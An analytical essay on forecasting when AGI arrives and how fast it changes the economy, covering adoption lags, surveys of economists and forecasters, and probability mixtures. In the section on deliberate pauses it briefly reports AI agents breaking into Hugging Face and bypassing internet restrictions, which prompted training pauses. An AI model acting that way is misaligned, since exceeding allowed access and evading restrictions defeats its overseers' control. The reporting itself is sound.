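The best-known argument for a long lag comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". It separates technological progress into three stages, which a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up diffusion,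 and Narayanan and Kapoor count most recent progress in generative AI as invention, with diffusion still a long way off.

In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson argues from history that AI will change the economy slowly. He regards AI as a general-purpose technology (GPT), which, like steam or electricity, is useful in nearly every industry. Earlier GPTs took decades to yield their value because firms had to reorganise their work and build up complementary equipment and skills. Hanson remembers similar claims about a fast new economy in the late 1990s, and says the economists who expected slow change were basically right. He is asking when AI will noticeably affect GDP growth or the share of people in work, and he considers millions of people paying about $10 a month for a chatbot far from enough to do that.

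Much of the delay with electricity came from the factory buildings. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories made their largest productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Personal computers went on sale in the 1970s, but the productivity boom that economists credit to information technology came in the late 1990s. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this boom added 0.65 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined.

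These precedents are good evidence about tools but weaker evidence about AI that can replace the person using the tool, because no technology has ever done that. Hanson says he isn't following the technical details closely and doesn't need to, but those details determine whether AI remains a tool. One reader of his post also argued that AI companies' valuations were too low for an industrial revolution within ten years, with OpenAI at $300 billion and all other private AI companies at perhaps $200 billion. Later valuations undermine that argument, since investors valued Anthropic alone at nearly $1.8 trillion in November 2026.

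### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI in some business function around the start of the year accounted for 32% of employment. The share is higher among individuals. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people in a separate survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, some of them presumably without their employer counting it.

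The growth rate is harder to measure because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks whether the firm uses it in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, Allen found that the share of firms using AI grew 68% in the year to September 2025. Under the new one, the share rose from 18% to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 (TechInformed, 2026). That is an annual pace of about 36%, but because the question changed, a forecaster can't conclude that adoption has slowed.

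Firms' plans are a useful guide to AI adoption over the next six months. In 2023, firms expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, their predictions were close to what happened.

The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to about 21% in roughly half a year. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at the same rate, half of firms will use it around the end of 2029 and 90% around 2035. It would then have taken about seven years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for half of firms to use AI for anything, and rebuilding a business around AI should take longer.

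Many firms that use AI have yet to profit from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit may understate the benefit, because a firm that passes its savings on to customers has no extra profit to report.

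AI can speed up work inside a firm without increasing the firm's output as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and users have no more time to try new programs. Coding is among the things AI does best, so these results are a reason not to assume that gains in other fields will reach users quickly.

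### Why firms may stop at partial automation

Even when AI could do a whole task, a firm may save more money by letting it do only part, because good accuracy is often cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, focusing on computer vision, where AI interprets images. They asked 3,778 experts how accurate the work had to be for 420 tasks from 263 occupations, then used experiments on training such systems to work out the cost of each level of accuracy.

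In a hypothetical example, a firm pays workers $100,000 a year to inspect photographs of damaged cars. An AI that handles 80% of the work costs $20,000 a year, one that handles 95% costs $40,000, and one that handles everything costs $200,000. The table gives each firm's total cost, including the wages it still pays.

| Share of the work AI does | One firm pays for the AI | Ten firms share the cost | 100 firms share the cost |
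|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $40,000 | $22,000 | $20,200 |
| 95% | $45,000 | $9,000 | $5,400 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

A firm on its own should stop automating at 80%, a group of ten should stop at 95%, and only a group as large as 100 should automate everything.

Li and colleagues found that firms acting alone would save money by automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply when everyone doing the same task can use one system. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a step toward full automation.

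The 11% figure is probably too low for language models, whose developers already spread the cost over millions of customers. But the reasoning behind it still affects which event should mark the end of the period. If the period ends only when firms stop using people for a task, it could continue indefinitely for tasks where achieving the last few percent of accuracy costs more than employing a person.

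### Output and jobs so far

American economic data don't yet show a clear effect from AI. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter. Output rose at a 3.7% pace while hours worked hardly changed. But one quarter is a noisy measure, and productivity rose only 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

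Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But the later period starts three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the period's average. Karger and colleagues use the GDP growth rate from 2021 to 2025, about 2.4% a year, as their baseline. Workers' share of output has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation is one of many possible causes.

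Employment data are also ambiguous. The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Retirements and tighter immigration have shrunk the workforce, so economists think the economy needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. Some say uncertainty, partly about AI, is keeping companies from filling vacancies, and young people are finding it very hard to get work.

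AI is also creating jobs through data-centre construction. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on this construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 after cutting 4,000 in 2025. A forecaster who used total employment to measure automation could mistake these new jobs for evidence that AI wasn't replacing anyone.

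### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours to complete.

Respondents gave overall forecasts and said what they would expect under different rates of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030, while costing no more and being just as reliable. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. They gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and 39% to a slow one.

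The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in American GDP. The brackets give the group's median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |

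The forecasts for later years are more informative, because the rapid scenario is reached only at the end of 2030. The median economist expects that some 15 to 20 years after AI has overtaken people at most work, economic growth will be slower than the average of about 4% a year that America had from 1951 to 1973. No group's median is close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

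Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption. In the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050, while superforecasters expected 33%. By the superforecasters' estimate, firms would still do most of their work without AI two decades after it had become better than people at most tasks.

These growth forecasts imply little automation. The economists expect GDP in 2050 to be 25% higher with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. Under the simple bottleneck formula, 1/(1 − s), automating another 20% of tasks would produce that gain. Economists also expect more people to leave the workforce in the rapid scenario, but adjusting for this raises that share only to about 25%. A forecaster who expects firms to automate half of all tasks by 2050 should expect much faster growth than the median economist does.

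Better forecasts of AI capability would do little to settle this. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Disagreement about what AI would do to the economy accounted for 16%, and most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists who picked the same scenario may have imagined somewhat different AI, which would make the 16% figure too high, but the gap between the two figures is large.

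The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth, which may have drawn their forecasts towards past rates, and it finished before most of 2026's models came out. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but gave similar economic forecasts. The growth figures are best treated as a summary of what economists believe about adoption, since nobody has data on an economy with this kind of AI.

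### Why AI could spread faster

AI products can reach customers much faster than electric motors could. Andrew McAfee of MIT, whom Hanson quotes, expects generative AI to have its effects sooner than steam or electricity because people can get it over the internet and instruct it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that firms need much more than that to get value from AI, and that many have found it hard to do so. The surveys support both views. About 41% of people were using generative AI for work within three years of ChatGPT's release, while most firms still weren't using AI at all.

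A better reason to expect a short lag is that a full substitute for a worker needs less reorganisation than a tool does. When a firm hires a remote employee, it provides a login, a manager and some tasks, and the employee works out the rest. An AI that could do the same would fit into firms' existing arrangements. A reader of Hanson's post suggested that AI might also do some of the reorganising, but thought this was a long way off. New firms built around AI could also take customers from older ones that refused to change.

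*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that even the Industrial Revolution is a fair comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and it isn't clear where they would go if AI could do that work too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The criticism is fair, because slow adoption of unreliable assistants is weak evidence about how firms would adopt a reliable substitute for workers.

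A lack of trust could still slow adoption of a very capable AI. In May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tests, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that this result wouldn't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. A hospital also has to satisfy regulators and insurers. A lag of three years is plausible for computer work that is easy to check and lightly regulated, but twenty years is more plausible for medicine, courts and physical work.

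### Deliberate pauses

AI companies and governments can also deliberately prolong the period before AGI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

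In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so these interruptions seem to have delayed it by weeks or a few months.

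Longer delays would probably require companies to act together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, but evaluators slow development only if a company acts on what they find. President Trump has said the United States won't be "putting on brakes".

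The effect of a pause on the forecast depends on which companies take part. Suppose AI would otherwise reach the end marker at the end of 2029, and the leading company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If only the leader stops for a year, the rival catches up after four months, so the date slips by about four months. If every company stops for a year, the date slips by up to a year. It also slips by a year if they all work at half speed for two years. Companies might recover some of the lost time by using chips and ideas they accumulated during the pause.

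A pause in training can make the period more valuable, because companies can keep selling the models they already have. If AI revenue is $1 trillion a year when the pause starts and customers continue buying, a one-year delay adds at least another $1 trillion to the total. If a company instead withholds a finished model, AI reaches the marker on time, but customers wait longer to use it.

Some of the earliest forecasts, including Lifland and colleagues' 2027 dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, do not account for deliberate delays. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has also published proposals for slowing AI development, including *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026.

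Anyone using such a forecast has to add the chance of a slowdown. For example, someone might give AI a 60% chance of reaching the marker by the end of 2029 without a slowdown and 20% with one. If they think a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, the overall probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

### From capability in 2029 to a changed economy

Suppose AI reaches the end marker in 2029, and by then firms have already handed over 5% of the work it affects. Adoption of new technology usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. A simple curve with that shape is

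share changed over = 1 / (1 + 19^(1 − t/L))

where t is the number of years since 2029 and L is the lag until half the work has changed over. The 19 makes the curve start at 5%.

| Lag until half the work changes over | Half changed over | 90% changed over | Share in 2035 | Share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2032 | 2034 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 8 years | 2037 | 2043 | 32% | 75% |
| 20 years | 2049 | 2064 | 11% | 21% |

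A two-year error in the capability date moves every date in the table by two years, while changing the lag from eight years to 20 moves the halfway point by 12 years. A forecaster who defines the period as ending when AGI comes into use should therefore spend at least as much effort on estimating the lag as on estimating the date of AGI.

Eight years seems a reasonable central value for the whole economy. It is close to the seven years it would take, at the current pace, for half of American firms to start using AI at all. Shifting the work itself to AI is a bigger step, but AI at the end marker would also be far more capable than today's products.

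### A laboratory, an employer and a finance ministry

For an AI laboratory planning its research and safety work, the period ends in 2029, because the laboratory can use its own models immediately. The adoption lag still affects its income. If the affected work is worth $20 trillion a year and AI companies collect 10% of the value of the work that switches to AI, they earn $1.9 trillion in 2035 with a three-year lag, about $650 billion with an eight-year lag and about $230 billion with a 20-year lag. A laboratory that signed data centre contracts expecting a three-year lag could go bankrupt if the lag were 20 years, even if it correctly predicted when AGI would arrive.

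An employer needs an estimate of the adoption lag in its own industry. Suppose an insurer is deciding in 2028 whether to train new claims handlers, and the training is worthwhile only if they are still needed in 2034. With a three-year lag, AI does 88% of the work by then, and the training is probably wasted. With an eight-year lag, AI does only 25%, so most of the jobs are still there. The insurer also has reason to watch its competitors, because a rival that adopts AI early could undercut its prices.

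For a finance ministry, the period ends when AI's use changes tax revenue and public spending. Suppose affected work provides 40% of the wages the ministry taxes and, as a worst case, displaced workers find no other taxable work. By 2035 the ministry would have lost 38% of its wage-tax revenue with a three-year lag, 13% with an eight-year lag and 5% with a 20-year lag. New jobs and taxes on company profits would make up some of this, but a budget that assumed a 20-year lag would be badly short if the lag were three years.

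The ministry should also prepare for outcomes far from the median. American labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 61.8% in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). For 2050, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 58% overall and 55% with rapid AI progress. But the economists' pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%.

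## Combining the estimates into one forecast

Extending the trends and adjusting them for faster research and slow adoption gives a forecaster several dates that are years apart. The last step is to combine them into a single probability for each year. Other people's overall forecasts, made from much of the same evidence, are a useful check, provided the forecaster notices that they concern different events.

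### What forecasters currently expect

The newest forecasts come from Lifland and colleagues and from a series of podcast interviews by Dwarkesh Patel. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, speaks for himself. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects a much longer wait for AGI. Patel gives his own view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives his forecast and quotes Dario Amodei's.

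The large surveys are older. The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the survey's dates. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the latest results from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of AGI questions.

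| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year | development doesn't slow |
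| thezvi | November 2026 | SAR | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | expected by 2030 | |
| Dario Amodei | early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | most likely 2026–2027, almost certainly by 2030 | |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | median August 2028 | |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | median October 2032 | |
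| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI able to take over the world, and doubling the rate of scientific progress | median 2038 | |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 | |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | median 2042 | |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | median 2098 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

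The dates run from 2027 to 2098, but both ends of that range overstate how much people disagree about the technology. The clearest example is the AI Impacts survey, whose 2042 and 2098 medians come from the same group of researchers. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to interpret as a belief about AI. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording probably explain part of it.

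The "every task" median has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. The 2042 figure deserves less weight than a sample of 1,580 researchers might suggest. Only 10% of those invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published in September 2026.

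The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is also easy to misread, because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), and the unconditional median is later than 2050. Lee notes that a system also counts as AGI only if it costs no more than five times as much as a person.

Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 are dates for different events, so the 13-year gap between them doesn't measure how much the two disagree. When Patel asked both for the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that it can.

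Amodei's forecast is the closest to being tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a 6% chance that powerful AI of the kind Anthropic describes would exist by early 2027, but put the chance of AI at least that capable within ten years above 50%. A forecaster can therefore reject the earliest date and still expect AGI fairly soon.

### How past forecasts have done

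In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Most of the predictions with a clear result were too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
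| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

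The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof.

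The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to 75%. The clearest miss was on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

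The scenario came out in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence 2.7 years later, at the end of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that progress would take 4.2 years, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, it would arrive in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their estimate to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. METR's November assessment later made their forecast much more aggressive.

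On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Her median would then be right only if the next doubling took the remaining ten months of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March she expected more than 100 hours, which would take three doublings, or one every 3.3 months. METR's tasks are too short to measure such long horizons, so nobody can check either forecast precisely.

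Todd and Cotra had made the same mistake. It was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so they placed their forecasts between the old trend and the new one. Progress then matched or exceeded the new trend. Their mistake was as much bad luck as bad judgement, since a forecast between two trends is sensible when the evidence doesn't show which will continue.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. But we learn little from this about whose dates for AGI to trust, because forecasters who expect AGI early and those who expect it late both made the prediction.

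### What 18 months can show

The record is good evidence against assuming that AI will soon return to its pre-2024 pace. It is weaker evidence that the earliest AGI forecasts are right, because the rows of the table aren't independent tests. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks, and probably revenue too. Anyone who expected fast progress, even for a bad reason, would have predicted all of these results well.

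The number of formal forecasts is small too. In three of Todd's five, the outcome fell within his stated range. If he meant those as 80% ranges and the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least twice in five attempts about 26% of the time. If the forecasts tend to miss together, even more misses would be unsurprising.

Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they look. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead. Even 300 days is short compared with the time left until 2035. No one has a record of predicting AGI itself either, and a person can be right about every benchmark but wrong about how much more AI needs to learn.

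Grades can also change quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's help to AI researchers was behind the *AI 2027* schedule. METR's November estimate put it ahead. Anyone who set weights by the February grade would have trusted the scenario least on the question where its forecast soon looked too slow. It seems reasonable for a good record to raise a forecaster's weight by about half, but not tenfold.

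### Putting the forecasts on one scale

Before combining the forecasts, the forecaster picks one end marker and works out what each forecast implies about it. Suppose the marker is TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecast of an earlier milestone sets an upper limit on the probability of TED-AI by the same date. If SAR has to come first, for example, thezvi's probability for TED-AI by the end of 2027 can't be higher than his probability for SAR. A forecast of a later milestone sets a lower limit. Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040, and since that includes cognitive work, his probability for TED-AI by 2040 must be at least 50%.

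Some forecasts can't be used as bounds. Metaculus's general AI system has to assemble a model car, which TED-AI needn't be able to do, but unlike TED-AI, it doesn't have to beat top experts. Either could come first, so the Metaculus median of October 2032 gives neither an upper nor a lower bound for a TED-AI forecast, though it can still serve as a rough check.

The forecasts also have to assume the same conditions, so before combining them, the forecaster adjusts any that assume no slowdown to include the chance of one.

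### Giving weights to models

Weighting the main explanations of how AI will develop works better than giving every person one vote. With equal votes, 1,580 survey respondents would dominate the result, though many of them had probably given the question little thought. The forecaster gives each explanation a full set of probabilities and weights it by how likely it is to be the best description. People's forecasts help to set both the probabilities and the weights.

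A forecaster should allow the explanations to differ a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. If the same split holds for forecasts of a date, the pooled forecast has about twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast and is about 1.4 times as wide. Averaging the experts' medians and then using a typical expert's range would therefore leave out about half of the variance.

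Even a single team's forecast can depend heavily on how it builds its model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model alone moved the group's median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years. A forecaster who relies on one model should therefore allow for an error at least that large, in addition to the spread the model produces.

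Revenue and capability trends need particular care, because they aren't independent. Customers pay more largely because models have improved, so a slowdown in capability would probably make both trends' dates too early at once. If two estimates have typical errors of s years and a correlation of r between them, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + r)/2)

Averaging two estimates that each have a typical error of three years cuts the error to 2.1 years if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 2.8 years if the correlation is 0.8. If revenue and time horizons point to the same year, that should make a forecaster slightly more confident, but far less so than agreement between two unrelated methods would.

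The November forecasts have a similar problem, since many of the forecasters were responding to the same METR report. If METR misjudged the redacted evidence, those forecasters will all be wrong. Treating each of their forecasts as independent support would count METR's judgement several times.

### Why the forecast needs a long tail

In a piece published by Forethought, Ord argues for broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He argues that well-informed people have disagreed for years, and that anyone with a narrow range has to assume that peers who disagree are almost certainly wrong. Many of those peers have broad ranges. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for TED-AI to arrive, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

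Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from three to 100 years. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which is enough to take seriously even though his median is 2038. He also worries that many people who hear only "2030" will take it to mean between 2029 and 2031, and will dismiss the whole subject if 2030 passes without transformative AI.

Disagreement among experts justifies a wide range only up to a point, because some experts are better informed than others and some published forecasts are out of date. Averaging every forecast equally would give the AI Impacts answers from December 2024 as much weight as forecasts made after METR's visit to Anthropic. New evidence should narrow the range if it distinguishes between the explanations. But most of the evidence concerns the next year or two of AI research, and it is much less informative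 about what happens if one ability proves hard to develop and holds AI back. This is a reason to move probability towards early dates while keeping a good deal of it after 2035.

### A worked mixture

In this invented example, the period ends when AI can do virtually all cognitive work. The forecaster considers three cases. In the fast case, AI automates AI research and progress keeps accelerating. In the middle case, AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, but chip shortages and tasks that are hard for AI slow progress near the end. In the slow case, today's methods never produce some essential ability, and researchers have to find new methods. The table gives the chance that the period has ended by the start of each year.

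| | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast case | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Middle case | 5% | 25% | 65% |
| Slow case | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Mixture with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% | 22% | 42% | 65% |
| Mixture with weights of 20%, 35% and 45% | 12% | 27% | 49% |

Each mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities in its column. With 40% on the fast case, 35% on the middle and 25% on the slow, the chance by the start of 2030 is

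0.40 × 80% + 0.35 × 25% + 0.25 × 5% = 42%

The probability then rises by about 22 points over the next five years. It reaches 50% after the first eight points, so the median is in late 2031 if the rise is even. If the forecaster instead puts 20% of the weight on the fast case and 45% on the slow one, the median is just after the start of 2035. Moving only a fifth of the total weight from the fast case to the slow one delays the median by more than three years, even though the probabilities within each case stay the same.

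Averaging the cases' medians instead would make the forecast depend too much on how late the slow case's median is. The fast case's median is the start of 2028, and the middle case's is early 2033. With 40% of the weight on the fast case, the weighted average is late 2037 if the slow case's median is 2060 and late 2047 if it is 2100, even though the forecast for the years before 2035 is the same in both. The mixture's median is late 2031 either way.

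The slow case matters much more to the tail. With a 40% weight on the fast case, the period has a 35% chance of lasting beyond the start of 2035, and the slow case contributes 21 of those 35 percentage points. If the slow case's median is 2060, the 80% interval for the mixture runs from 2027 to some time after 2060.

### Changing the weights after a surprise

New evidence should shift weight toward the cases under which it was more likely. The forecaster multiplies each case's weight by the probability of the evidence under that case, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

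Suppose the forecaster starts with 20% on the fast case, 35% on the middle and 45% on the slow, then learns that AI has nearly doubled one company's pace of progress. Beforehand, they would have put the chance of this at 60% in the fast case, 30% in the middle case and 17% in the slow case. Multiplying each starting weight by the matching chance gives 12%, 10.5% and about 7.7%, which add up to roughly 30%. Dividing each by the total gives new weights of 40%, 35% and 25%. This one observation moves the median from just after the start of 2035 to late 2031.

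That assumes the observation is reliable. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the report would have appeared whichever case was true, the weights move only to 30%, 35% and 35%, and the median only to mid-2033. This smaller update seems closer to right for evidence that outsiders can't inspect.

A result expected in every case should not change the forecast. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters in advance which results would raise their probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. AI beating people at open-ended, month-long research projects would raise their median probabilities to about 20%. AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long research tasks would barely change them, because many of the respondents already expected that by 2027. It is useful to record such expectations beforehand, because after a striking result it is easy to believe that one's favourite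 case had predicted it.

People with different expectations should also react differently to the same news. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate of nearly two times is a large surprise for him. thezvi had already concluded from the companies' own statements that progress was accelerating, and so updated only slightly.

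Sometimes an observation is improbable in all the cases. If the fast, middle and slow cases had given it probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1.7%, the new weights would be the same as if they had given it 60%, 30% and 17%, because only the ratios matter. But the forecaster should suspect that none of the cases is right. The AI Futures Project was in roughly this position after METR's report.

The same rule applies to evidence of slower progress. Naam finds slow growth in AI's reliability on OpenAI's real research tasks. Suppose the chance of seeing such slow growth was 25% in the fast case, 40% in the middle case and 60% in the slow case. The weights on the three cases then change from 40%, 35% and 25% to 26%, 36% and 38%, and the median moves from late 2031 to early 2034.

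Each year that passes without AGI is evidence for the slower cases. If the period hasn't ended by the start of 2030, that rules out four-fifths of the fast case's probability but only a twentieth of the slow case's. The weights change from 40%, 35% and 25% to 14%, 45% and 41%, and the chance of the period ending in the following five years is 39%. The forecaster's median therefore moves from late 2031 to after the start of 2035, which doesn't imply that the 2026 forecast was a mistake.
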